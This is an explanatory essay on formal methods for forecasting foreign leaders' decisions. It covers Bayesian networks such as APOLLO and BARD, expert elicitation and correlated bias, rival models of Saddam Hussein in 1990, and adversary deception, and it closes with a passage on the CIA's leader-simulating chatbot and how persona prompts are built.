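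This table is small because only one arrow points to the variable. With many arrows, it would grow so large that the experts would lose patience with it, as they did with Davis's decision tables. SIAM, another program of the period, avoided this problem by labelling each cause as a promoter or an inhibitor and assuming that the causes work independently. Sticha and colleagues warned that modellers need to check the independence assumption for each problem.

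### Working the strike example by hand

Suppose analysts receive a reliable report that the leader has left the organisers alone. They update the forecast by multiplying each option's starting probability by the matching number in the first column of the table, then dividing each product by the sum of the products.

| Option | Before the report | Chance of leaving organisers alone | Product | After the report |
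|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the country | 2.85% | 0.90 | 2.57 | 5.3% |
| Make concessions | 18.1% | 0.60 | 10.86 | 22.3% |
| Hold a referendum | 5.17% | 0.50 | 2.59 | 5.3% |
| Accept arbitration | 10.5% | 0.75 | 7.88 | 16.2% |
| Wait out the strike | 39.3% | 0.60 | 23.58 | 48.4% |
| Repress the strikers | 24.1% | 0.05 | 1.21 | 2.5% |

The products add up to 48.7, so the probability of repression falls to 1.21 ÷ 48.7, or about 2.5%, and the probability of waiting out the strike rises to about 48%. The total also shows that, before the report, the model's probability that the leader would leave the organisers alone was 48.7%.

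The odds form of Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The chance of leaving the organisers alone averages about 0.625 across the five other options, which is 12.5 times the 0.05 under repression, so the report divides the odds of repression by 12.5. It does little to favour waiting over the other peaceful options, because the chance under waiting, 0.60, is slightly below their average. Waiting becomes more probable mainly because repression has lost most of its probability. An analyst who told a minister that the report "points to" a waiting strategy would be overstating the evidence.

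### How much depends on one number

The 0.05 is a judgment about how this leader would prepare a crackdown. Another expert might object that a leader planning to use force could leave the organisers free for a few weeks, to see who joins them or to avoid provoking crowds before the troops are ready. Suppose this expert puts the chance at 0.30 instead.

The product for repression is now 24.1 × 0.30 = 7.23, and the total rises to 54.7. The probability of repression is now about 13%, more than five times as high as before. Everything else in the model, including the report, is the same.

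The same change would matter far less elsewhere in the column. Raising the figure for waiting by 0.25, from 0.60 to 0.85, increases the probability of waiting from 48% to 57% and leaves repression at about 2%. The forecast is more sensitive to changes in small probabilities because the calculation depends on ratios, and 0.30 is six times 0.05. People are rarely good at telling a 5% chance from a 10% chance, but in this table that difference would double the forecast of repression to almost 5%.

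The problem remains when experts express the judgment in words. In the standard vocabulary of American intelligence reports, "very likely" means 80–95%. If the experts agree that a leader who intends repression is very likely to act against the organisers, the chance that he leaves them alone could be from 5% to 20%. The forecast of repression then ranges from 2.5% to 9%.

The disagreement is also easy to miss during the meeting. Until somebody reports on the organisers, both experts' tables give repression the same 24.1%.

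As more evidence arrives, any single estimated probability matters less. Sticha and colleagues show the forecast after three weeks, when five of the variables are known, including limited violence and the leader's firm control of the army. The probability of repression has fallen to 0.12%, and the probability of waiting has risen to 68%. Replacing 0.05 with 0.30 would raise the probability of repression to only about 0.7%. But the estimates for the other four observations came from the same people at the same meeting. If they misunderstood how the leader prepares a crackdown, several of their estimates could be wrong in the same direction. A warning in the third week may also be too late to be useful.

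### Adding personality

APOLLO can also adjust the forecast for the leader's personality. The team used six traits from political psychology:

- a positive image of others;
- a belief in one's own control over events;
- a need for power;
- conceptual complexity, or the ability to see several sides of a question;
- distrust;
- acceptance of risk.

The leadership analysts were more comfortable with the six traits, but the five-factor model, the standard description of personality in academic psychology, had more research behind it. The modelers therefore linked the six traits to the five-factor model.

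At first the team connected the traits directly to the decision. This produced "interesting and believable results", but it took too long and forced analysts to make hard judgments about psychology. The team then added a layer of six tendencies between the traits and the decision, such as conflict versus cooperation and acting alone versus consulting colleagues. Psychologists estimated how the traits affect the tendencies, and analysts filled in tables connecting the tendencies to the options.

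The leader in the strike example rated very high on need for power, high on distrust and low on conceptual complexity. Entering that profile raised the probability of repression from 24.1% to 40.2% and lowered that of concessions from 18.1% to 6.5%, before anyone entered evidence about the organisers. This roughly doubled the odds of repression, as would a report with a likelihood ratio of 2, and an analyst would ask for the source of such a report.

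Some of the support for the shift comes from data. Raters who knew the leader could fill in a validated questionnaire, and a program called Profiler+ could score the leader's speeches. The model allowed for error in each kind of measurement. But the step from a trait to a tendency relied on psychologists' estimates, and the step from a tendency to repression on the judgment of the analysts in the room. Research on the five-factor model may show that someone is distrustful, but it does not show how often distrustful leaders use force against strikers.

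Personality is likely to matter here. Kaarbo (2018), in *Personality and International Politics*, writes that leaders' characteristics may count for more when the situation is ambiguous or changing quickly and when authority is concentrated at the top. A national strike against a powerful leader fits that description. In *Bringing the Leader Back In* (2025), published by the London defence institute RUSI, Consuelo Thiers argues that governments neglect this research. Thiers recalls that President Carter studied CIA profiles of Anwar Sadat and Menachem Begin for the Camp David talks in 1978, but also acknowledges that it is unclear how consistently governments use evidence-based methods to analyse leaders.

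Weber (2019), in *Individuals matter, but the situation's the thing*, draws on social psychology to argue that the situations people believe they are in strongly shape their behaviour, and that managers often blame problems on personality instead. Analysts who have spent years studying one leader may well do the same.

The adjustment may also count the same information twice. The experts who produced the original 24.1% already knew this leader, and they had given revolution a 69% chance of being the main objective, which is not a neutral estimate for an average head of government. If they had a domineering and suspicious leader in mind when they filled in the first tables, adding a personality profile would count those traits again. The team could have checked for this by asking people who did not know the leader's identity to fill in the situational tables.

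With personality included, the organisers' treatment still matters, but repression starts from a higher level:

| Chance of repression | Without personality | With personality |
|---|---|---|
| Before the report | 24.1% | 40.2% |
| Organisers left alone, using 0.05 | 2.5% | 5.2% |
| Organisers left alone, using 0.30 | 13% | 25% |

The same report on the strike can therefore leave the probability of repression at 2.5% or 25%, depending on two judgments that the report does not help settle.

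Better data could replace some of this guesswork. *Psychological Characteristics of Leaders (PsyCL)* (Schafer and Lambert, 2022) describes a dataset of leaders' traits scored from their speeches with Profiler Plus, a program from the same family. Researchers could match these scores with what each leader did when facing a strike or an uprising, though comparable cases may be scarce. That would at least base the link between distrust and repression on observed behaviour.

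### Adjusting the model until it makes sense

After adding each variable, APOLLO's builders run what-if tests. They set one variable to an extreme value, see how the forecast changes, then try other variables and combinations. If a result looks wrong, they look for changes to the tables that would produce one the analysts think "makes sense". Sometimes the analysts make those changes, and sometimes they leave the tables alone because they find them more convincing than the result they expected.

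These tests catch mistakes. Suppose someone had entered the last row of the strike table backwards, so that it gave a 0.75 chance that a leader who chose repression would leave the organisers alone. The report that they had been left alone would then raise the probability of repression from 24% to 28%. Nobody would expect restraint towards the organisers to make a crackdown more likely, so the group would look for the error and find it.

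Analysts who revise a model when its results surprise them can discard a correct forecast. If they expect the leader to compromise, they will probably check a forecast of repression more closely than a forecast of concessions. After a few rounds of revision, the model produces only the results they expected. It then appears to be independent support for their view, although it only reflects that view.

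The group also cannot tell from one result which number to change. Suppose it feels that the probability of repression should be about 13% after the report. It can raise the 0.05 to 0.30, as the second expert suggested, or keep the 0.05 and raise the starting probability of repression from 24% to 66%. Both changes give 13% for this report, but they imply very different views of the leader.

A table often conflicts with an expected result. CEDIL's *Formalising theories of change as Bayesian causal models* describes work with two teams evaluating development projects. The experts stated their beliefs directly and also predicted the effects on hypothetical beneficiaries. In both teams, their stated beliefs differed from those their predictions implied. A mismatch is a good reason to ask the expert more questions, but it does not show which answer is better.

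APOLLO stores each version of the model with the date, the user and the supporting documents, so a later reader can see who changed a number and when. The team asked the group to look at the model again after a day or more, when people may be less attached to what they said in the meeting.

### Ranking the variables and setting alerts

Once analysts have a working model, they can use it to judge which variables deserve attention. APOLLO ranks them by mutual information, which is how much, on average, finding out the value of one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Mutual information is measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty.

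In the strike example, the initial uncertainty about whether the leader will choose repression is about 0.80 bits. Learning how he treats the organisers removes 0.31 bits on average. If the disputed table entry is 0.30 instead of 0.05, and the other two entries in its row shrink in proportion, learning this removes less than half as much uncertainty. The disputed number therefore affects the ranking too, and analysts who use the ranking to decide what intelligence to collect might focus less on the organisers. Mutual information can't reveal this problem by itself, because it compares variables and is calculated as if the numbers in the tables were correct. Analysts have to change the numbers one at a time to find out which ones the forecast is sensitive to.

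When people disagree about an important number, Sticha and colleagues recommend using the disagreement to decide what further intelligence to request. In the strike example, the analysts could ask how this leader treated organisers before earlier crackdowns, which is much easier to research than whether he will use violence this time.

APOLLO also alerts users when new evidence moves the probability of an outcome across a threshold they have chosen. The developers planned to connect it to a program that would sort incoming reports by their relevance to each variable, but had not yet done so in 2005. Because the alerts depend on the probabilities in the tables, they have the same weaknesses. If an analyst sets the threshold for repression at 10%, the report on the organisers moves the forecast below that threshold only if the model uses one expert's number rather than the other's.

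### What a network can correct

In APOLLO's group meetings, participants all watched the same screen, so the first person to speak could influence every number that followed. A later project, BARD, funded by the US intelligence agencies' research body, IARPA, tried to improve on this. *BARD* (Nicholson, Korb and colleagues, 2020) describes a system in which analysts work under pseudonyms and must attempt each step alone before they see anyone else's answer.

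BARD also makes the tables easier to fill in. It can turn each row into a question and accept either percentages or standard phrases. If an analyst leaves a row blank, the program gives every state an equal share, which can affect the result. For example, if the last row of the strike table were blank, the chance of leaving the organisers alone would be set at one third, and the probability of repression would come out at about 14% after the report.

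Networks are most useful when several pieces of evidence affect one another. Nicholson and colleagues give the example of a swimmer tested for steroids. The chance that she cheated starts at 1%, rises to 32% after one positive test and reaches 96% after a second. Then her doctor confirms that she took an approved medicine that can also cause a positive result, and the chance falls to 49%. Many people don't lower their estimate enough when they learn of another explanation. A network makes this adjustment automatically if its builder has included the medicine.

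Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020), in *Individuals vs. BARD*, tested the whole system on 256 people. They assigned some to 25 teams using BARD, and 58 others worked alone with ordinary office software. On three reasoning problems the teams did much better, by 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations of the control group's scores. The design does not separate the benefit of the networks from that of teamwork, although the researchers had found gains from each in earlier experiments. IARPA's independent trial ended early because too many volunteers dropped out.

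Each test problem supplied the probabilities that participants needed. Analysts of a foreign leader have to estimate their own, which is the hardest part of APOLLO's method, and the experiment provides little evidence about how well they can do it. Korb and colleagues compare a Bayesian network to a calculator, which combines numbers correctly whether or not they are the right numbers. The network would calculate correctly from an expert estimate of 0.05 even if that estimate were wrong.

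### MITRE's method

APOLLO depended on the few people who could fit in a room. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, has developed a way to consult many more. *Decision-Support Tools for National Policymakers* (Ford, 2022) explains it using the example statement that Nowehr, an invented country, follows China's lead at the United Nations.

The modellers begin with a map of possible causes. Chinese loans might make the statement more likely to be true, while a state visit to Washington might make it less likely. Experts reject some of the links and add others. They then play an online game for six to ten people, taking the roles of the governments, banks and agencies involved, and the modellers revise the map again.

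A larger group of experts then answers a long series of questions about the links, one pair at a time. They judge whether each link is valid and use a slider to show how strong it is compared with another. One expert might give a 75% chance that American sanctions on Chinese port operators would reduce Nowehr's interest in Chinese contracts. The modellers combine the answers and transfer them (by hand in 2022) to a commercial program that builds a Bayesian network. The user can then change a policy or an assumption, see the effect on Nowehr's vote, and get a list of the most influential factors.

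Ford believes that experts are most reliable on narrow questions about what causes what, so the questions do not ask them to recommend a policy or predict the final outcome. A National Academies report on intelligence analysis offers some reason to keep the questions narrow. It cites Philip Tetlock's finding that foreign-policy specialists forecast political events little better than well-informed lay people. But a narrow question such as "how likely are sanctions to reduce Nowehr's interest?" still requires a forecast, and experts may be no better at answering it than broader ones.

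Pairwise questions also miss combinations that a row in APOLLO's full tables can describe, such as a leader who wants to use force but does not control the army. MITRE's experts judge one link at a time, with everything else equal. The patent application for DESIM, the software behind the questions, is titled *System and Method for Creating a Simulation Model via Crowdsourcing*. It includes a simple version that multiplies each influence by its weight and adds up the results. That version has the same flaw as the weighted sum in Davis's escalation example, where strong motives made up for a missing capability. The 2022 method feeds the weights into a Bayesian network, which can represent preconditions, but only if somebody supplies the numbers for the combinations.

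Ford acknowledges that the method takes many hours of experts' time and that his illustrations use invented data. The paper shows how the parts of the method fit together, but there is no evidence yet that its forecasts are good.

### What more experts can and cannot correct

With enough experts, errors that differ from person to person largely cancel out. One expert may misread a question, another may have just read an alarming report, and a third may always give extreme answers. A larger group is also more likely to include someone who knows how the country's courts treat detained organisers, or who notices that the map lacks an important cause.

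MITRE, in MITRE's *Descriptive to Executable Simulation Modeling*, promises a "less biased picture" than one person could produce. That is reasonable if the experts' biases differ. If they share a bias, averaging preserves it. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of sources with related errors is worth only a smaller number of independent ones. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a simple formula for a panel of k judges whose biases have a correlation of ρ:

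effective number of judges = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Averaging the judgments of twelve experts whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 reduces bias about as much as averaging those of 1.1 independent experts. At a correlation of 0.3, twelve experts are equivalent to 2.8 independent ones, and a hundred to only 3.3. A bias that every available expert shares is worse still, because averaging doesn't reduce it at all, however many people take part.

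Averaging twelve people's estimates reduces the random error to about 0.29 times that of one person's, so the combined estimate will look precise even if it is badly wrong. Experts on a closed country are likely to have correlated views because they read the same few sources, attend the same conferences and often trained under the same people. If all twelve believe that this leader always arrests his opponents before he uses force, their estimates will all be close to 0.05.

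Adding language models to the panel may not help much. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that different models make correlated errors, and that the correlation is stronger among more capable models.

A large panel can at least reveal disagreement, if the modellers preserve it. DESIM lets them use the average of the experts' answers or draw from the full range. Suppose half the experts in the strike example say 0.05 and the other half say 0.30. The average, 0.175, implies about an 8% probability of repression after the report. An official who sees only that figure will not learn that half the answers imply 2.5% and the other half 13%.

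## Keeping rival models and allowing for deception

When half a panel estimates a probability at 0.05 and the other half at 0.30, the two halves may have different pictures of the same leader. If so, the average of their estimates reflects a view that nobody on the panel holds. Analysts can instead build two or more rival models of the same adversary and keep them all in use. In 1991, Davis and Arquilla made it a basic rule of their method that analysts should develop at least two models of the opponent and carry both through to the decision.

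An intelligence service usually settles on the most probable account of an adversary, policymakers plan around it, and the other accounts drop out of the discussion. Davis called this the "tyranny of the best estimate". In his 2002 paper in Kulick and Davis, he blamed imperfect intelligence, exhaustion and mirror-imaging, but also the risk that colleagues will call people in government too soft or too hawkish if they press a contrary view.

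### When the likelier model gives the worse advice

Suppose a country has massed troops on a small neighbour's border, and an outside power must choose a response. Analysts assign a 75% probability to a cautious model, in which the country wants concessions and will withdraw its troops once it gets some. They assign 25% to an ambitious model, in which it will conquer the neighbour unless somebody stops it. The scores below are invented.

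| Policy | If the cautious model is right | If the ambitious model is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassure the country and keep forces away | +10 | −100 | −17.5 |
| Warn it privately and move ships closer | +4 | −20 | −2 |
| Send troops to the neighbour | −5 | −10 | −6.25 |

An official who plans on the more likely model chooses reassurance, which leads to disaster if the other model is right. Weighting each score by the probability of its model gives reassurance an average of 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 100 = −17.5. The private warning has the highest average, although it is not the best policy under either model. Reassurance has a higher average than the warning only if the probability of the ambitious model is below about 7%.

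The result depends on how bad a conquest would be. If reassurance scored −30 under the ambitious model instead of −100, it would average 0 and be the right choice, even with a 25% chance of failure. A second model is therefore worth keeping when the preferred policy would do very badly under it. If the same policy is best under both models, analysts can put off choosing between them.

### Building the second model

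A useful rival model differs from the first in something that could change what the adversary chooses, such as the adversary's aims, its tolerance of risk or its view of the country it faces. Davis looked for alternatives by talking to people outside the usual circle of experts and by running war games with players picked to provoke debate. He also advised analysts to think less about an adversary's presumed character and more about the pressures and options it faces.

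Changing the tolerance of risk can be enough. Davis (1997), in *Decision Modeling as an Aid to Strategic Planning and Crisis Action*, gives a formula for how a leader might combine the three outcomes in a decision table:

overall assessment = (a × likely + b × best + c × worst) ÷ (a + b + c)

The analyst turns the words into numbers, from −2 for "very bad" to +2 for "very good", and rounds the result back to a word. Suppose an invasion's likely outcome is good (+1), its best outcome is very good (+2) and its worst is very bad (−2). Two leaders who agree on these outcomes can still choose differently because they weight them differently. A risk-taking leader who ignores the worst case and counts the best case double (a = 1, b = 2, c = 0) gets 5 ÷ 3, or about 1.7, which rounds to very good. A cautious leader who ignores the best case and counts the worst double (a = 1, b = 0, c = 2) gets −3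 ÷ 3 = −1, which is bad.

A devil's advocate also argues for the unpopular view, but Davis and Arquilla thought this practice often failed. An advocate can stop after attacking the consensus, whereas a second model has to assess the same options as the first and produce its own forecast, and analysts keep using it at every later stage.

### Two models of Saddam Hussein

In the summer of 1990 Iraq was in debt after its long war with Iran. Its president, Saddam Hussein, accused Kuwait of pumping too much oil and driving down the price, and he moved an army to the border. Iraq invaded on 2 August.

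Davis describes Model 1 as the American intelligence community's best estimate before the invasion. In this model, Saddam has an economic problem. Kuwaiti production lowers the price of oil, American trade restrictions hurt Iraq further, and he wants Kuwait and Saudi Arabia to ease his old debts. A leader who reasons this way might threaten Kuwait to get money, but would probably stop once he got it.

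In Model 2, Saddam faces the same economic troubles, but he also believes that the United States and the Gulf states are conspiring to squeeze him, and he sees Iraq's weakness as an obstacle to becoming one of the great men of the region's history. Davis arrived at this version by taking seriously some of Saddam's more bitter and bombastic speeches. Davis thought that nearly every expert would have accepted all the factors in both models as significant, but that the prevailing view gave some of them little emotional weight.

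The two models share several traits and differ in others:

| Attribute | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ruthless and ambitious | Strong | Strong |
| Short of money and frustrated | Strong | Strong |
| Able to reverse course | Strong | Strong |
| Pragmatic, and cautious after an earlier setback | Strong | Absent |
| Sensitive to American power not yet in the region | Strong | Some |
| Willing to take risks in some situations | Some | Strong |
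| Grandiose | Some | Strong |
| Contemptuous of American will | Absent | Strong |

The two models also differ on the risks of taking all of Kuwait. The Saddam of Model 2 thinks the United States might defend Kuwait at once or send forces to Saudi Arabia. An immediate defense of Kuwait would be very bad for him but looks unlikely, since President Bush's advisers had little enthusiasm for a confrontation in the Gulf. He also doubts that the Saudis would allow American forces in. If they did, he expects them to tire of the Americans and economic sanctions to last only about six months. He judges the risks to be marginal at most and rates conquest as very good overall, whereas the Saddam of Model 1 rates it as very bad.

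Davis and his colleagues chose these ratings themselves, by trying to think as each Saddam would. In their table of risks, if the Saddam of Model 2 had thought an immediate American defence of Kuwait even moderately likely, his risks would have been high or very high, whatever else he believed. This implies that a firm American warning might have prevented the invasion under Model 2, though it would have added little under Model 1.

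### The July 1990 game

In July 1990, Davis and his colleagues ran a war game for officials from several American agencies about what to do if Iraq threatened Kuwait. According to his 2002 paper, the players spent two hours repeating the conventional wisdom that any such threat would be bluster. They then worked through what-if questions based on an early alternative model of Saddam. When Iraq invaded a few weeks later, Davis and a colleague wrote a short paper on the dilemmas and options and sent it to high officials the same day.

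One player was a senior intelligence officer, whom Davis does not name. Davis writes that this officer, influenced by the game, was "perhaps the earliest" in the crisis to conclude that Saddam was about to invade. Davis refers readers to the journalist Bob Woodward's book *The Commanders*.

This account of the model's success comes from its builder, twelve years later, and the officer may have had other reasons for concern. Analysts had already called Saddam a risk-taker, according to The National Interest's *When Deterrence Failed*, and Charles Allen, the National Intelligence Officer for Warning, warned of an invasion about a week before it came. *When Will We Listen?* (Mitzel, 1997) draws on Allen's first-hand account of why the government missed the signs. Without a similar account from Davis's officer, nobody can separate the effect of the game from that of the troop reports arriving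 at the same time.

Davis's accounts also conflict about when the modelling began. In 1997 he wrote that it started after the invasion, so that he and his colleagues "had no trouble constructing a model to explain it". In 2002 he wrote that they began before the invasion and continued in earnest after it. Both statements could be roughly true if the game used only a sketch of the model. The detailed diagrams, attribute lists and risk tables seem to have come after the invasion on 2 August, and Davis and Arquilla documented the work in 1991. Labels such as "late July 1990" on the tables give the date being described, not the date of writing. The game is therefore evidence that somebody seriously considered an aggressive Saddam before the invasion, but the full explanation of the invasion was developed in hindsight.

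### How well the two models have held up

Events after the invasion tested the models more fairly. Davis says that the models correctly predicted that Saddam would not pull out of Kuwait in a compromise, and that he and his colleagues used them to write papers for officials during the war. Many experts had expected a withdrawal. On 15 January 1991, the deadline for Iraq to leave, the Washington Institute's *A Quick and Decisive War?* (1991) noted that events had contradicted both President Bush's "gut instinct" and Washington's conventional wisdom. But when two models make opposite forecasts, one of them will be right whatever happens, so the success is impressive only if the wartime papers told officials which model's forecast to believe.

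Arquilla and Davis (1992), in *Extended Deterrence, Compellence and the "Old World Order"*, applied the same pair to four earlier crises, calling Model 1 the incrementalist and Model 2 the conqueror. The crises were Colombia's attempt to take Panama in 1903, Italy's invasion of Ethiopia in 1935, North Korea's attack on the South in 1950 and China's bombardment of the island of Quemoy in 1958. In the Italian case, they argue, Britain saw Mussolini as the incrementalist and Hitler as the conqueror, when in 1935 Mussolini wanted an empire and Hitler's aims were modest. They concluded that the two models worked quite well. But they selected only crises in which deterrence had failed, and they knew how each one ended before classifying its leader. The two types are also broad enough to fit almost any aggressor.

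Later research suggests that neither model may have had Saddam's main motive right. Chardell (2023) argues in *The Origins of the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait Reconsidered* that Saddam expected about five years of unrivalled American power after the Cold War, and feared what the United States and Israel would do with it. Kuwait's overproduction of oil then persuaded Iraqi leaders that its royal family had joined a conspiracy against Iraq. Model 2 includes the conspiracy but puts ambition at the centre. The difference matters because an American warning that would have restrained Saddam if he was driven by ambition might have confirmed his suspicions if he was driven by fear. Davis's 1997 paper mentions a third possible image, of an opponent who feels cornered and surrounded by enemies, but the two published models of Saddam leave it out.

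Both models also assume that Iraq was in financial trouble. Another analysis from the Washington Institute disputes this, pointing out that Iraq earned 70% more from oil in 1989 than in 1986 and raised its allocations for civilian imports by 16% in July 1990. Saddam may have felt short of money anyway, and the models describe his beliefs rather than Iraq's actual finances. Still, analysts who only compare two models will not notice an error that both contain. Scholars were still arguing about Saddam's motive a decade later, when Freij (2001), in *Self-Image and Role Definition as a Cause of War*, weighed the popular economic explanation against his hopes of leading the region.

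### What rival models cost

A minister who asks what an adversary will do and hears two answers may conclude that the analysts don't know, or may take the answer that suits a policy already chosen. Analysts can also use rival models to avoid blame, by pointing afterwards to whichever model was right. Recording a probability for each model before the event can reduce this temptation.

There is also no obvious point at which to stop adding models. If an adversary's aims, risk tolerance and view of its opponent can each take two values, there are already eight possible models. Davis thinks two or at most three are enough, partly because analysts can vary the assumptions inside each one, and partly because people in high-level meetings can handle that many. The second reason concerns only the limits of meetings, and two or three models may not cover what an adversary could do.

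As evidence accumulates, one model usually starts to look better and people want to drop the other. Davis regards dropping it as a serious error because leaders change their reasoning as events unfold. Saddam invaded and then refused for months to leave, much as Model 2 would suggest, but he quit suddenly after the American ground offensive. Analysts who had dropped the model of a more cautious Saddam in August would have had trouble anticipating that.

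The Iraqi army's presence on the Kuwaiti border, like the massed troops in Zlotnick's example, was about as consistent with a bluff as with an invasion. Analysts need indicators for which the rival models predict different results, but the adversary partly controls which of these indicators they see.

### Evidence that the adversary has chosen

An adversary who knows an analyst's model can supply the evidence the model predicts. Suppose analysts put the chance of an attack at 25% and treat a visible troop withdrawal as a sign of peace. They saw such withdrawals in 60% of past crises that ended peacefully and in 5% of those that ended in an attack. The likelihood ratio is 12 in favour of peace, so a withdrawal lowers their estimate of the chance of attack to about 3%.

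Now suppose that an adversary planning to attack knows how the analysts think and would stage a withdrawal half the time. The probability of seeing a withdrawal before an attack becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.525. The ratio falls to 0.60 ÷ 0.525, or about 1.1, so the report should barely change the analysts' estimate of whether an attack is coming.

| Chance that an attacker stages a withdrawal | Likelihood ratio for peace | Chance of attack after a withdrawal |
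|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | 2.7% |
| 10% | 4.1 | 7.5% |
| 50% | 1.1 | 23% |

Even a 10% chance of deception nearly triples the remaining risk. But analysts who assume that every reassuring report is staged can never learn that the danger has passed. It helps to look for signs that are hard to fake. A government can drive tanks away from a border and bring them back two days later. If it also sends its reservists home and moves its ammunition to distant depots, it gives up some of its ability to attack.

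Rival models make deception harder as well. An adversary who wants to deceive an analyst with only the cautious model only has to be seen doing what a cautious leader would do. If the analyst also checks for the preparations an ambitious leader would need to make, the adversary has to hide those too.

### What they think we think

To judge whether a signal is staged, analysts need to know what the adversary believes about them. They can use nested models, in which the model of the adversary contains the adversary's model of the analysts' side. That inner model can also contain a picture of the adversary. Davis thought that each further layer needs much less detail, but that the third still matters.

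He gives an example from the 1991 war. Iraqi commanders did not believe that American forces would seriously consider an attack through the western desert, because they were mirror-imaging, they underestimated American technology, and the Americans kept their plans secret. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who led the coalition forces, understood that the Iraqis had this mistaken model of the Americans.

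The Allies had exploited a similar error before the Normandy landings of June 1944. German commanders expected the main invasion near Calais, the shortest crossing from England. The Allies reinforced this expectation with an imaginary army group in south-east England, using false radio traffic, dummy landing craft and reports from double agents. After the landings, the Germans could still explain Normandy as a diversion, and they held forces near Calais for weeks.

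The philosopher Thagard (1992), in *Adversarial Problem Solving*, simulated this deception with ECHO, a program that scores how well explanations cohere. ECHO gives each claim an activation between −1 (rejected) and +1 (accepted). Claims have positive links to the evidence they explain and negative links to claims they contradict. The program updates the activations repeatedly until they stop changing:

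new activation = old activation × (1 − decay) + input × distance to the limit

The input is the activation of each neighbouring claim or report multiplied by the strength of its link, all added together. The limit is +1 if the input is positive and −1 if it is negative.

In a simplified version with invented evidence, the claims "the main landing will be at Calais" and "the main landing will be in Normandy" have a link of −0.06. Each report has a link of 0.04 to the claim it supports, and the program treats every report as fully accepted. The decay is 0.05.

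| Reports supporting Calais | Reports supporting Normandy | Calais settles at | Normandy settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.71 | −0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.40 | 0.56 |

Adding one more planted report for Calais moves Normandy from barely accepted to rejected, although the evidence about Normandy has not changed. In the last row, the analysts have dismissed all the Calais reports as fakes, and the conclusion reverses. In the full ECHO program, they could enter "the army in the south-east is an invention" as a separate claim, but someone has to think of that possibility before the program can evaluate it.

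Thagard was simulating an episode whose outcome was well known, so his work helps explain how people can come to accept a false story but gives little idea of how often a program like ECHO would detect one. Deceivers also try to make their stories coherent, and a planner who knows which story the enemy finds most coherent can invent reports to fit it.

### Committing too early

In *Analytic Abduction*, Pareschi (2026) argues that if an adversary can anticipate an analyst's reasoning, committing too early to one explanation creates an "attack surface", a computer security term for the points where an intruder can get in. Pareschi's framework scores each candidate explanation and sets a threshold it must pass before anyone commits to it. The threshold is higher when a mistake would do more harm. An explanation that scores 0.7 would pass a threshold of 0.6, but would stay open alongside its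 rivals if higher stakes raised the threshold to 0.9. Decision-makers then receive the competing explanations with their weights, and a list of the evidence that would distinguish them.

One of Pareschi's two demonstrations concerns a cyberattack. An intruder can combine familiar tools in a new way, and analysts who identify attackers by their tools may mistake the attack for a known type. Pareschi's framework also examines how the parts of the attack fit together. The demonstration is a worked example, not a trial against a real opponent. The framework assumes that its list of possible causes includes the true ones, so, like ECHO, it cannot find a deception that nobody has thought to include.

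A high threshold can also help an adversary who gains from delay. Such an adversary only needs to keep two stories plausible until the attack begins, and doesn't need anyone to believe the false one. Pareschi answers that decision-makers can act sensibly before resolving the ambiguity. That is possible when some policy is tolerable under both models, as the private warning was in the border example. If every available policy would be disastrous under one model or the other, they still have to decide which model to act on.

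## Using a language model to speak as the adversary

Analysts ask a persona model questions in ordinary language, and it replies in the first person, as if it were the adversary's leader. They can question a cautious version of the leader and then an ambitious one within a minute. Building rival models by hand takes days or weeks for each one.

### The CIA's chatbot

The New York Times revealed in January 2025 that the CIA had spent two years developing a chatbot that lets analysts talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers (reprinted in The Star as *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders*, 2025). The tool is meant to help predict how those leaders will behave. Analysts have traditionally done this by writing profiles based on spies' reports and public information. CSIS's *Intelligence Advantage* reviewed declassified assessments of African leaders from 1961 to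 1987 and concluded that the CIA had understood why those leaders felt as they did about dealing with American presidents.

Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, praised the chatbot as an app that the agency could "rapidly deploy and get out to production". In software, "production" means everyday use, so analysts were probably already using it. The CIA has not disclosed which language model it chose, which leaders the tool covers or what material it draws on. Spies' reports go into the written profiles, but nobody has confirmed that they go into the chatbot. No record of its accuracy is public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it predicts leaders' behavior better than the profiles do.

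The agency's wider use of AI is better documented. *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (Bajak, 2024) reported that by May 2024 thousands of analysts across the 18 American intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a CIA system that summarises unclassified material and answers questions about it. At the time, Mulchandani advised treating such systems like a "crazy, drunk friend", who may be insightful but also makes things up.

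In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had run more than 300 AI projects the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reported that Ellis expected AI "co-workers" in all the agency's analytic platforms within two years. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reported that they would help draft key judgments and check drafts against professional standards, but would not do the analysts' thinking. It may be hard for them to help draft key judgments without doing some of that thinking, since those judgments are a report's main conclusions.

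CIA director Ratcliffe (2026) went further in a speech that June, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*. He promised the agency would take "smart risks" with AI and correct course as it went, but said only people could decide which path to follow. He did not mention the leader chatbot. In September 2026, the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence published two articles on how the profession should adapt. Schlickenmaier, in *Software-Defined Intelligence*, warned that the agencies could become obsolete without noticing, and Martin, in *AI and expertise*, discussed delegating analysis to AI.

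### What goes into a persona

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text from everything before it. Lawfare compares ChatGPT to an actor who improvises. The developer of a persona model therefore controls the performance mostly by choosing the text that comes before the analyst's question:

- instructions, which name the leader and the date and tell the model to stay in the role;
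- a profile of the leader's aims, beliefs, temperament and political position;
- passages from speeches and reports, which a search program retrieves because they resemble the question.

*LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) used a simple version of this recipe to simulate American voters. Each prompt contained instructions to be objective and reflect the persona faithfully, then the persona, then a multiple-choice question. The experiments varied how much of the persona a language model had written. That amount also matters when simulating foreign leaders, because a model fills gaps in a profile with its own guesses about what such a person is like.

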